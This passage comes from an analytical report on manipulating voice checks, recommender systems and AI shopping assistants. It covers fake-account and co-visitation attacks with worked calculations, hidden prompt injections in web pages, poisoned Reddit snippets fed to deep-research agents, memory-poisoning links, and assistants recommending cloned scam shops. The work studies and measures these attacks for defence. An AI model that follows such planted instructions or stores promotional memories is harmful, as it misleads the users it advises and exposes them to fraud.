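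The withdrawal of both products doesn't prove that voice clones had beaten them. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the fraud consultant Simon Marchand blames the end of Voice ID on Amazon's own handling of it. As the headline suggests, Amazon's customers could also move to another voice product, so a supplier's exit doesn't mean that its customers gave up voice checks. Shearman (2026), in *When Voice Is No Longer Proof*, describes voice checks as still widely used in finance and public services.

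Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints, according to Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). That is fair for a speaker check with no detector, such as the early Voice ID, but overstated for a check with a good one. A good detector would have stopped most of the synthetic calls in Microsoft's test, though perhaps not enough to protect a large balance.

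Yubico's *What the European Central Bank's October 2026 AI cyber mandate means* reports that on 7 July 2026 the bank told eurozone banks to prepare a plan for AI-enabled cyber threats in general by 31 October. As Yubico describes it, the instruction doesn't ban voice checks. Yubico, which sells security keys, recommends that banks start with identity checks in call centres and for staff with special access.

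### What the thief needs

Someone who hides a command in a podcast can reach every listener with one recording, without knowing who they are. A thief using a voice clone has to choose a victim, find out where they bank, and get a recording of their voice. The thief may also need a customer number or date of birth, and has to repeat most of this work for each new victim. However, a successful attempt can give the thief access to the money in the victim's account, whereas most hidden commands only open a window or place a small order.

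Suppose the research takes three hours per target and one target in 20 loses money. Each success then takes 60 hours of work on average, which makes sense for an account holding $50,000 but not for one holding $500. The most exposed customers are therefore wealthy people whose speech is already public, such as executives on recorded calls with investors.

An abusive partner or a relative is an exception. They may already have the victim's voice messages, know the victim's date of birth and have seen letters from the bank, so the attack costs them very little. A small balance doesn't protect a customer from someone who mainly wants to see where the customer spends money.

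### Deceiving a person instead

A thief can also use a cloned voice to deceive a person, with no automated check involved. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* describes an entrepreneur who sent several million francs to an account in Asia. Over two weeks of calls, he believed he was talking to a trusted business partner. McConvey's (2026) *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* reports a larger case, in which fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram.

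Neither loss is evidence about the error rate of a voice check. The Swiss victim had the authority to send the money, so the fraudsters only had to persuade him. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites a review of 56 studies that found people detect deepfakes too inconsistently to be relied on, although most such studies use short clips without context.

Companies that sell detectors often combine the two kinds of attack in their figures. Pindrop claims that more than half of fraud attempts in healthcare call centres now involve AI-generated elements, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes can duck dated detection tools, need new layers of protection*. Those elements include automated bots and the probing of telephone menus as well as synthetic voices, so a hospital can't tell from the claim how many callers used a cloned voice. Pindrop also profits if hospitals are worried.

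The two kinds of attack can be combined at the call centre's help desk. Any service that sometimes refuses real customers needs another way to let them in, usually a member of staff who asks questions. TechTarget's *Deepfakes are killing biometric trust* warns that attackers often succeed by targeting support staff instead of the biometric check. A thief could fail the voice check on purpose, blame a sore throat and answer the questions with stolen data. When a bank tests its voice check, the testers should also fail it deliberately and record what the staff then ask for.

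## Fake accounts and fake behaviour in recommender systems

The kettle seller in the earlier threat model needs only a small change in what thousands of shoppers see, whereas a thief with a cloned voice needs one large success against one chosen customer. The seller can try to shift what shoppers see by adding false records to the log that the site's recommender system learns from. Researchers call this shilling, the use of fake accounts, ratings or behaviour to make a recommender system promote or demote an item.

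Attackers often promote an unknown item by associating it with a popular one, so that the site shows it to the popular item's audience. Wang and colleagues also describe attacks that try to make all of a site's recommendations worse, often to benefit a competing site. The method for each attack depends on what the site records.

### Ratings

Some recommenders work from ratings. To predict how much a user will like a film, the software finds people whose past ratings resemble that user's and checks how they rated it. Write *r̄* for a person's average rating, *r* for their rating of this film, and *w* for how closely their tastes match the user's. Adding up over the matching people *v*, the prediction for user *u* is

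$$\bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v w_v\,(r_v - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v w_v}$$

Suppose a user gives films 3.5 stars on average and has two equally close matches, who each rated a particular film one star above their own average. The user's predicted rating for that film is 4.5 stars. If two fake accounts match the user just as closely and rate the film two stars above their averages, the prediction rises to 5. A fake account therefore has to resemble real users as well as rate the target film highly. Films with few ratings are the easiest to promote, because the fake accounts can make up most of the matches.

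The software can instead compare films and predict a user's rating of one from that user's ratings of similar films. Fake accounts can't change those ratings, so they can only affect the prediction by making films look more or less alike.

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) ran one of the first systematic tests of shilling, building on experiments by O'Mahony and colleagues. They used a stored set of about a million ratings that 7,463 people had given to 3,404 films on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group. They chose 22 target films, ranging from popular ones to one that nobody had rated, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. In the more effective version, each fake user gave the target films the highest or lowest rating and rated all the other films close to their averages.

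Under the method that matches people, a user's first 40 recommendations contained an average of 0.57 target films before the attack. Adding 25 fake users to promote those films raised the average to more than 7, and adding 100 raised it to about 11. Under the method that compares films, 100 fake users raised the average only from 0.24 to about 0.5.

Demotion worked on both methods. With 100 fake users, the target films lost more than 70% of the places they had held. But in a cruder attack, where the fake users rated the other films at random, the method that compares films recommended the target films more than three times as often. Lam and Riedl weren't sure why. An attacker who can't see which method a site uses could therefore help a rival by mistake.

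These fake users would have been hard to hide, since each rated all 3,404 films. They also made up 1.3% of the site's users, which would mean about 134,000 accounts on a site with 10 million users. But the attack increased the average error in the recommender's predictions by at most 0.023 stars, so an operator who monitored only that figure would probably have missed the attack.

### Shared views, a worked example

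Online shops often have too few ratings to base recommendations on, but they have plenty of page views. A co-visitation occurs when the same user views two items, usually in one browsing session. If many shoppers view the same two kettles, the site shows one beside the other under a heading such as "People who viewed this also viewed".

Suppose the tenth item in the list beside the best-selling kettle has 500 shared views, or co-visitations, with that kettle, and the new kettle has 20. If the site ranks items by this raw count, the seller needs 481 fake co-visitations to overtake the tenth item, since 480 would only tie.

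Raw counts favour products that everybody looks at, so a site may correct for popularity. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, explain that a method published by Amazon amounts to dividing the shared views by the square root of the two items' total views multiplied together. Let the new kettle have *c* shared views and *p* views in total, and the tenth item *C* shared views and *P* in total. The best-seller has *b* views. Each of the seller's *m* fake co-visitations adds one to *c*, *p* and *b*, so the new kettle overtakes the tenth item when

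$$\frac{c+m}{\sqrt{(b+m)(p+m)}} > \frac{C}{\sqrt{(b+m)\,P}}$$

The best-seller's views affect both sides equally and cancel out. Squaring what remains gives

$$\frac{(c+m)^2}{p+m} > \frac{C^2}{P}$$

If the new kettle has 100 views in total and the tenth item has 10,000, the right-hand side is 25, and the seller needs at least 39 fake co-visitations instead of 481. A seller who forgot that the fake views also raise the new kettle's own total would calculate 31, which is too few.

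The answer depends heavily on how popular the two items already are:

| New kettle's total views | Tenth item's total views | Fake co-visitations needed, ignoring the rise in the kettle's total | Number really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 31 | 39 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 204 | 216 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 139 | 294 |
| 100 | 500 | 204 | 551 |

In the last row, everyone who viewed the tenth item also viewed the best-seller, as might happen with a replacement lid for that kettle. Dividing by popularity then makes the seller's task harder than under a raw count, but it makes the task much easier when shoppers view the tenth item alongside almost everything.

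YouTube described a stronger correction, which divides by the total views without taking the square root. With this correction, the new kettle in the first row of the table would be ahead of the tenth item without any fake views, because a fifth of the kettle's views are shared with the best-seller, compared with a twentieth of the tenth item's. YouTube also required a minimum number of views to keep very obscure items out of the list. If that minimum were 500, the seller would need 400 more views of the new kettle.

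With 200 accounts, the seller could produce 39 co-visitations by using 39 of them once each. But shops often hide these totals, so the seller would have to guess them, add fake views gradually and watch the list.

### Tests on live sites

Yang and colleagues did this on five live sites, choosing 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each. They spent about a week estimating the hidden numbers, then ran the attack for three weeks from a single server, using software that repeatedly opened pairs of pages in the same session. A promotion succeeded if the target item appeared in the list beside another item, and a demotion succeeded if it disappeared from that list.

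| Site | Places in the list | Fake co-visitations every 12 hours | Average result for a promoted item | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | About 2,400 | Appeared beside more than 200 videos | Popular videos needed more fake views |
| eBay | 5 | 2,400 | Appeared beside fewer items than on YouTube | Hidden view counts; anonymous visits counted for little |
| Amazon | 4 | 3,000 | Appeared beside some slow-selling products | The list disappeared once a product sold better |
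| Yelp | 3 | 3,000 | Appeared beside more than 20 restaurants | Few suitable restaurants in each city |
| LinkedIn | Not given | Not given | Appeared in about 15 more lists | The site asked for complete personal details |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the limits on fake co-visitations applied to each item or to all 40 together. On YouTube, the limit of 2,400 every 12 hours comes to about 100,000 in three weeks. If that limit applied to each video separately, each of a video's 200 or so places took about 500 fake co-visitations, including the wasted ones. If all 40 videos shared it, each place took far fewer.

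More than half of the attempts on YouTube succeeded. The videos that a promoted video appeared beside had more than 600,000 views in total, or roughly 3,000 each, but that counts every view since they were uploaded. If these videos get 1% of their lifetime views in a typical week, the promoted video would be shown about 6,000 times a week.

On eBay, the researchers had to register ten accounts by hand, because the site gave much more weight to visits from registered users. Amazon was even harder to manipulate, because it showed the list based on views only beside products that had sold fewer than about five times in a certain period. Beside products that sold better, it showed a list based on purchases, which an attacker could influence only by buying things. On a site with that rule, the kettle seller couldn't use fake views to appear beside the best-seller.

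Demoting an item took more effort than promoting one. An attacker can't delete genuine views, so they have to promote several lower-ranked items until these push the target off the list. On Yelp, some restaurants never lost their place, possibly because they had paid for it.

These experiments are strong evidence that the attack worked on the real products of the time. The paper does not describe a comparison group of untouched items, but a randomly chosen video is unlikely to have gained 200 places in three weeks by chance. The researchers experimented on other people's videos and listings, and tried to demote 20 of them on each site. They argued that the risk was very low and reported the attacks to the companies.

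### Changing one person's history

An attacker can also falsify a single user's record instead of adding to everyone's. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) built web pages that made a visitor's browser contact YouTube without the visitor knowing. YouTube then recorded that the visitor had watched certain videos for a long time, and recommended other videos that people often watched alongside those.

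The researchers tried to promote videos from 100 existing channels, using new accounts with no viewing history. For each channel, they then acted as the victim and opened 114 other videos. YouTube listed 20 to 40 suggestions beside each one and reserved two places for personal recommendations. The promoted videos filled both places every time.

If no suitable link between two videos existed, the attacker could create one. Xing and colleagues uploaded two videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. They report that a few of these paired viewings were enough to link the videos, which had only 65 and 68 views. They also briefly raised most of the websites they tested in victims' Google results, and made Amazon recommend products they chose, if these were already reasonably popular.

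An account with no history is the easiest to manipulate, because it has no real activity to outweigh the false record. The attack reached only people who visited the attacker's page while YouTube could recognise them. A site can block this attack without changing its recommender by refusing to record activity that the user didn't start.

### Promoting an item through another one

Later research has tried to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *IndirectAD* that earlier attacks typically needed to control more than 1% of a site's users. Their method begins with a second product, called the trigger item, that is easier to get recommended to the people the attacker wants to reach.

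The attacker trains a private model on a public sample of the site's data and uses it to find a trigger item, the product that a few fake accounts could promote most easily. The fake accounts then interact with both the trigger item and the target product. As the recommender learns to show the trigger item to more people, it also learns to associate the target with it. For the kettle seller, the trigger item might be a teapot that already appeals to the shoppers the seller wants to reach.

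Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD on four stored datasets and three recommenders. On Amazon book data, IndirectAD with ten fake accounts placed the target item in the first 20 recommendations for 1.14% of a group of users with similar tastes. With five fake accounts, it reached 0.38% of them. An older method with ten fake accounts reached none.

These small percentages represent few people. All the results for that group are multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% probably represents 12 people and 0.38% represents four. When the target users were a random third of everyone in the dataset, ten fake accounts reached 0.40% of them.

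The results for MovieLens are weaker. The paper gives two figures for how often one recommender showed the target without an attack, 5.36% and 5.82%. A single fake account raised the second figure to 6.20%. That gain is smaller than the difference between the two unattacked figures, so it could be ordinary variation. Three fake accounts raised the first figure to 6.51%, which is a more convincing gain.

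Mao and colleagues tested shares of fake accounts as low as 0.05%, which would mean 500 accounts on a site with a million users. They don't claim that 500 would be enough, and they warn that their results aren't direct evidence about large commercial platforms. They also assume that the attacker has a sample of data from the same site or a closely related one, which might be hard to get if the target is a new shop.

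### Fans who edit their playlists

Music services can train software on the order of songs in people's playlists to predict what should come after the first few songs. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked whether fans could use this to promote a little-known artist by each adding one song to a playlist they already had.

The researchers simulated the fans using a million playlists that US Spotify users had made between 2010 and 2017. They picked some at random to represent the fans, added a new song to those, and trained a recommender that Deezer had used for its customers. Then they counted how often it recommended the song for 10,000 playlists it hadn't been trained on.

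The song's position in the playlist made a large difference. Most songs in the data were rare, and nearly half appeared in only one playlist. If a fan puts the new song directly after the rarest song in a playlist, the recommender has few other examples of what follows that song, so one placement can strongly affect what it learns.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured the result as amplification, which is the share of unseen playlists that got the recommendation divided by the share of playlists the fans controlled. The last column below multiplies amplification by the share the fans controlled, which gives the share of unseen playlists that got the recommendation.

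| Playlists controlled by fans | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Unseen playlists for which the recommender chose the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Even groups with less than 0.01% of the playlists could get up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before a popular one, so that the recommender learned to suggest it wherever the popular song might come next. With 2% of the playlists, this gave an amplification of about 10, so the recommender suggested the song for roughly a fifth of unseen playlists.

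The fans would need to know which songs are rare, and the table assumes that they know this exactly. Using play counts copied from Spotify's website in 2024, a group with 1% of the playlists still achieved more than 85% of the full effect, and one with 0.1% achieved about half. The playlists were at least seven years older than the play counts, so fans working with current data might do better.

In an example they call purely illustrative, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner suggest that an amplification of 25 could turn $40 of royalties into $1,000. The example assumes that plays rise in proportion to recommendations, but people also find songs through friends, searches and the radio, and skip many of the songs a service recommends.

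These fans are in the same grey area as fans who play a song all day to raise its chart position. Each fan adds one song to one real playlist and may well enjoy it, but chooses its position to influence what other listeners are recommended. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person with many playlists, or an artist who is already famous, could use the same method.

A fraudster with 200 new accounts would have more work to do than 200 fans. The playlists in the experiment were genuine and contained 66 songs on average, and the attack relies on the recommender using those songs to infer who would like the new one. The fraudster would have to invent plausible playlists, and a fraud team may check new accounts more closely than old ones.

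### Who gets worse recommendations

In the kettle example, the loser is always the seller in tenth place, who may never find out why sales have fallen. In the playlist experiment, the loss was spread across songs ranging from obscure to popular, and no single artist suffered much. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced one the listener would have wanted in fewer than 15% of cases.

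These attacks affect some users more than others. IndirectAD worked better on people with similar tastes than on a random group, because one trigger item can appeal to all of them. New users are probably more vulnerable to false entries in their own history, like those in the YouTube experiment, because they have few genuine entries to outweigh them. A site that measures only the average quality of its recommendations could miss serious harm to a small group, such as parents looking for a particular kind of car seat.

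Shoppers can also distort ratings without meaning to. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people who saw a manipulated prediction tended to move their own rating towards it. Removing fake accounts would not remove such ratings, because they come from real people.

All of this evidence comes from fake records that researchers designed. Real fraudulent reviews may affect different people, since fraudsters often choose targets according to who is paying and don't optimise the rest of each account's behaviour. An operator could check this by training one recommender on its full log and another on the same log without the accounts it has since banned for fraud. Differences between their recommendations would show which users and sellers the fraud had affected, though only for the fraud the operator had caught.

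### From a stored dataset to a sale

The results on ratings, trigger items and playlists come from stored data. Only the experiments of 2013 and 2017 changed what live services recommended, and those services may have changed since. The newer live test by NATO StratCom COE measured whether the platforms removed the fake activity it had bought, not whether they recommended the posts to more people.

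Scale is the most obvious difference between a stored dataset and a large site. The book dataset in the IndirectAD tests had 21,965 users, so ten accounts were a noticeable share. Such a test cannot show whether a site with 100 million users would require the same number of accounts, the same percentage, or something in between. The co-visitation formula suggests that the size of the site may matter less than the figures for a few competing items. A seller could need the same 39 fake views on a small site as on a huge one, if the products involved are equally obscure.

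Tests on stored datasets also leave out the work of a fraud team. If a filter removed half of the fake co-visitations before they counted, the seller would need about 78 instead of 39, which is still easy. A filter that recognised the pattern and closed all the accounts would end the campaign. The number of fake actions is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the chance of getting caught is reported with it.

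A live recommender also keeps learning. In the tests on five live sites, changes took one to two days to appear. In most tests on stored data, the researcher trains the recommender only once, on genuine and fake records together. On a live site, new genuine behaviour keeps arriving and may weaken the effect of the fake records.

Large services often choose recommendations in several stages. The first might select a few hundred candidates from millions of items, and the second might rank them using other information, such as price, delivery time or the user's recent searches. Further rules may remove near-duplicates or insert adverts. Fake co-visitations could get the new kettle through the first stage but not affect its ranking in the second. Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether their attack would work on a newer deep-learning recommender that Google had described for YouTube.

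Finally, appearing in a recommendation list may lead to few sales. Suppose that 40,000 shoppers open the best-selling kettle's page during the week, and the seller reaches the goal in the threat model, so that 5% of them, or 2,000 people, see the new kettle in the first ten items. If one in ten of them clicks on it and one in 20 of those who click buys it, the seller sells ten kettles. To sell the 500 the seller hoped for, the seller would need 2 million people to visit the page in a week.

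The total could be higher if the 200 genuine clicks keep the new kettle in the list after the fake ones stop. A test on stored data can't measure that effect, because the shoppers in that data made all their choices before the new kettle appeared.

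## Planted text that steers the recommendations of AI assistants

A shopper who asks an AI assistant for a good kettle gets a few recommendations with reasons, instead of a long list of products. A seller would gain a lot from having its kettle among them, and may not need fake accounts to get it there. Assistants draw on what people write, so the seller can try to influence one with a single well-placed sentence.

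### From question to recommendation

Suppose the shopper asks which kettle is best for hard water. The assistant searches the web and combines what it finds with anything it has stored about the shopper. The search engine returns a snippet, an extract of about 25 words, for each page, and the assistant may use only the snippets or open some of the pages. There is usually too much text for the language model, so the assistant's software selects what the model will receive.

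Planted text can fail to influence a recommendation at any step. The search engine may not return the page, the software may discard the passage, or the model may receive it and recommend something else. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) compared three open-source deep-research agents, which are assistants that run many searches and write a report with sources. One agent, STORM, retrieved an average of 28 pages per question, while another, OmniThink, retrieved only six. For each part of its report, OmniThink also keeps just the three passages closest in meaning to the subject. This removes some planted text, but it doesn't check whether a passage is true.

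The seller can influence an assistant's recommendations in three ways. One is to publish persuasive false content, such as an invented test result on its website or praise from a made-up customer. The model may use this as evidence, just as it would use a genuine review.

The seller could instead hide an instruction in a web page, telling any AI assistant to put this kettle first. White text on a white background, for example, would be invisible to shoppers. This is indirect prompt injection, used here to change advice rather than to open a window or send an email.

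The third way is memory poisoning, which has to succeed only once for each user. The planted statement can then affect answers even if the assistant never retrieves the seller's page again.

Instructions are easier to filter out than false praise, because a kettle review would not normally contain instructions to an AI assistant. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect false praise by its style. They compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones, using three standard measures of how predictable a text is to a language model. The planted text was slightly more predictable, so a filter that discarded unpredictable writing would have removed genuine comments first.

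### Invented facts and invented companies

Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, showed that false content can take little work to create. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says he was tipped off that people were influencing chatbots simply by publishing articles on their own websites. He then wrote a fictitious page about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing results from a South Dakota contest he had made up.

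Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the job took Germain about 20 minutes, and that both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then credited him with the talent. It adds that almost nobody searches for this topic. No honest page competed with Germain's or contradicted it. The test shows that one quickly made page can change an answer on a live product, but a kettle seller has to compete with thousands of existing reviews.

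For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, invented a brand and made a website for it, then put 56 questions to eight AI products. Many of the questions assumed things that had never happened, such as a defective product or a surge in sales. In the first phase, two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 correctly. Perplexity failed about 40% and confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. Gemini often didn't treat the brand as real because it found no trace of it elsewhere. The misleading questions partly caused these failures, so not all of them show that planted text worked.

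Another marketing agency, Fractl, placed an invented company in simulated search results and gave those results to nine models. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that six of the models recommended the company in 94% to 100% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out. Fractl gave the models the false material directly, so the test did not measure how hard it is to get a search engine to return it. Still, such a wide gap between models given the same material suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

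Fractl also found that roughly half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice. If someone plants text, asks one question and sees their product recommended, it may therefore have appeared by chance. Testing with an invented company avoids this problem, because a model has almost no chance of naming it without the planted text.

### Short comments on popular pages

A new website may never appear in a search, but assistants are much more likely to find a comment on a page they already use. Zhang and colleagues asked the three agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel a broadband contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where the public writes the content, mostly Reddit. The agents also retrieved some pages repeatedly, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11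 questions comparing products. An attacker who adds a sentence to such a page doesn't have to predict how anyone will word a question.

The researchers didn't post anything. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words promoting a made-up business or product to one snippet. If the search engine hadn't returned the chosen page, nothing changed, and the made-up name never appeared in the report. In these results for one altered page per topic, the last column is therefore the product of the two before it:

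| Agent | Altered page reached the agent | Name appeared, when the page reached the agent | Name appeared, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The 38% to 51% range in the paper's abstract comes from the middle column. The range in the last column, 22% to 37%, is the better estimate of how often the attack worked in this test.

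In one run about Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas, the altered report still recommended a well-known local restaurant and added the fictitious one further down. Getting onto such a list is easier than getting to the top. Zhang and colleagues also counted any mention of the name as a success, which would include a warning against the product.

The results varied widely by subject. When the altered page reached the agent, a made-up roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but a made-up cryptocurrency investment appeared in 0% to 30%. The researchers suggest that a new breakdown service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives, while a model may be more likely to treat an unknown cryptocurrency as suspect.

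A real attacker would face obstacles that the test removed. The researchers chose each page after seeing which ones the agents retrieved for these questions, whereas an attacker would have to guess from ordinary searches. A moderator might delete the comment. If it survived, it would still have to appear in the search engine's 25-word snippet, drawn from a thread that might run to thousands of words. If only half of the comments reached the snippet, Co-STORM's rate would fall from 31% to about 15%.

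Another version of the experiment avoids the snippet problem. The researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end, and altered three pages per topic instead of one. The planted words were at most about 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but the made-up name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all runs. The end of a thread is a poor position, so an attacker who used fake votes to move the planted comment up might do better.

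All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The models in Fractl's test differed greatly, so a current model could produce very different figures.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without publicly posting false comments, so they only counted those agents' sources. Gemini Deep Research took 623 of its 5,157 citations, or 12%, from sites where the public writes the content. OpenAI's agent took three out of 748. Antipov (2026) reported on the study under the headline *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"). The study didn't show that anyone could do this, and the count for OpenAI's agent gives the headline little support, although the agent may read pages that it doesn't cite.

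After the press covered an early draft of the paper, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying to plant such text there. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from such forums through Co-STORM, using snippets altered to promote a nonexistent supplement. The altered text reached the agent 99 times, and the fake supplement's name appeared in 46 reports, or 10%. That rate is high for questions about what is safe to take, but lower than in the main test, probably because the questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same page.

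### Statements planted in memory

Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" buttons, published in February 2026, examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found about 50 distinct requests to store promotional content in the assistant's memory, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and law.

Every case involved a real business, and one of these businesses sold security products. The most aggressive requests went beyond naming the company as a trusted source and put a whole sales pitch into memory, with product features and selling points.

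The companies could add the button to their websites with free, ready-made code or a plugin, so they didn't need to develop the technique themselves. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". Microsoft thinks the tools explain why the practice spread so quickly.

These numbers cover only attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the statement, or whether any later answer changed. The count probably misses many attempts, since it would include a button on a web page only if somebody emailed its link.

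Even once stored, a statement affects a purchase only if the user later asks a relevant question and the statement changes which company the assistant recommends. A request to remember a blog as a good source may just make the assistant cite that blog more often.

A tester could measure the effect on recommendations by opening two new accounts, clicking the link in one, and asking both the same question many times in separate conversations. If the assistant recommended the company in 20% of answers without the planted memory and 30% with it, the tester would need about 290 answers from each account for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Answers vary so much that ten from each account would show almost nothing.

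The request in the link also arrives in the box where users type. One of the protections Microsoft lists for its assistant, Copilot, separates the user's instructions from outside content, but a request in that box looks like the user's own. The assistant could treat text from a link as outside content, or ask the user before storing anything from it.

Microsoft also warns about sites that contain both a company's articles and public comments. An assistant that has stored such a site as authoritative may give the comments the same weight as the articles. A company that planted the memory to promote itself could then help a fraudster who posts in the comments. Microsoft doesn't report a case of this.

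### Fake and abandoned shops

In June 2026, Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found copies of retailers' websites, including those of Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, among ChatGPT's shopping results. Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, reports that these sites offered discounts of up to 80%, took customers' payment details and delivered nothing.

Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, tried to measure how common such recommendations are. In September 2026 it put five questions about each of 151 brands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 6,795 answers, an average of three per question from each service. In the results, published in November, risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

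Podqi classed 718 of the 4,437 web addresses in the answers as risky, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). Podqi suspected 351 of these of being fakes, and the other 367 were dead. Nobody can lose money at a dead address today, but a criminal could buy it and open a fake shop there.

The answers counted as containing a risky site include those that warned the shopper about it. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of these answers recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning. Since 9% of all answers contained a risky site, about 5% of all answers recommended one. Some of those sites were dead, so the share of answers that sent shoppers to a working fake was probably lower.

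The type of question mattered too. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that questions about a brand's regional websites produced a risky site in 16% of answers, including answers about some 40 brands that have no regional shops. When a shopper assumes that a local site exists, a fake with the country's name in its address can look like the right answer. Questions about where to buy a brand produced a risky site in only 6% of answers, but just one of those 82 risky answers came with a warning.

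Large brands had about half as many problems as small ones. The hot-dog test suggests this is partly because a fake page about a small brand competes with fewer genuine pages.

Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, and Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) notes that one of the tested brands, Madhappy, is a Podqi client. Podqi also wrote the questions and chose the brands, some of which counterfeiters often copy, so its percentages don't describe everyday shopping. Infobae also mentions a July test in which another company, Searchable, asked the same three assistants more than 72,000 questions about British shops. Among answers that contained web addresses, Perplexity gave a dead, copied or wrong one in 10%, Gemini in 5% and ChatGPT in 4%. Perplexity did worst in both tests, but Gemini and ChatGPT ranked in the opposite order, so the difference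 between those two is weak evidence that either is safer for shoppers.

Neither test shows how the bad addresses got into the answers. A brand may have abandoned an old site that other pages still link to, or the model may have produced a plausible address by mistake. Criminals may have built a fake shop to attract people from ordinary search engines, without thinking about assistants. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have deliberately "poisoned" ChatGPT's results with the cloned shops.

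An investigator could test whether planted text led an assistant to recommend a fake shop by checking the shop's pages for text written for assistants and seeing whether an ordinary search engine ranks the shop just as highly for the same question. If the search engine does, the assistant may only be repeating its mistake. The shopper could lose money either way, but a filter for hidden instructions would not stop a fake shop that relies on an abandoned web address.

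### Where optimisation becomes deception

Companies can legitimately try to influence how assistants describe them. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation (SEO), the older business of improving a site's place in search results. Research that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that an authoritative tone, quotations and statistics can affect whether an assistant uses a page. The kettle seller could publish real measurements of limescale, which would also help shoppers. Invented measurements would influence the assistant in the same way, so a page's style doesn't show whether it is deceptive.

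Some marketers claim that optimising for AI has raised their customers' profits, though the evidence Zhang and colleagues cite for this consists of anecdotes and marketers' own case studies. But Lily Ray, an SEO specialist at the agency Amsive, called the situation dangerous and told the BBC that fooling chatbots was "much easier than it was to trick Google two or three years ago", according to Futurism.

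Google has extended its definition of spam to cover this practice, which it describes as "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dates the change to 15 May 2026 and says it applies existing rules instead of adding new ones. A site that breaks the spam rules can lose its place in search results.

The new wording, if read literally, could cover almost any optimisation, since all of it aims to influence the answer. The older rules are more specific. SEO Sherpa's *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole* lists several, including rules against mass-produced pages and against cloaking, which means showing a search engine different content from what visitors see. A white-on-white instruction to recommend a kettle resembles cloaking, but it is less clear which rule, if any, covers a single false but well-written review on the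 seller's own site. SEO Sherpa is a marketing agency and offers website audits alongside its account of the change.

Microsoft instead compares planted memories to adware, software that shows unwanted adverts, because both persist and arrive without the user's clear awareness or consent. By that standard, a "Summarize with AI" button that plants a memory is deceptive even if the company behind it is the best in its field.

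The rule suggested earlier for threat models, whether users would object if they knew why their results had changed, settles most of these cases. Few shoppers would mind if an assistant recommended a kettle because its maker had published honest test results, but most would mind if the praise came from an employee pretending to be a customer, even if it was accurate. A maker's own list of the year's best kettles, with its own product at the top, is harder to judge. Visitors to the maker's website can see who wrote the list and discount it, but an assistant may repeat the ranking without giving its source. The assistant's provider could remove much of that problem by having the answer name the maker as the source.

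### What the companies have changed

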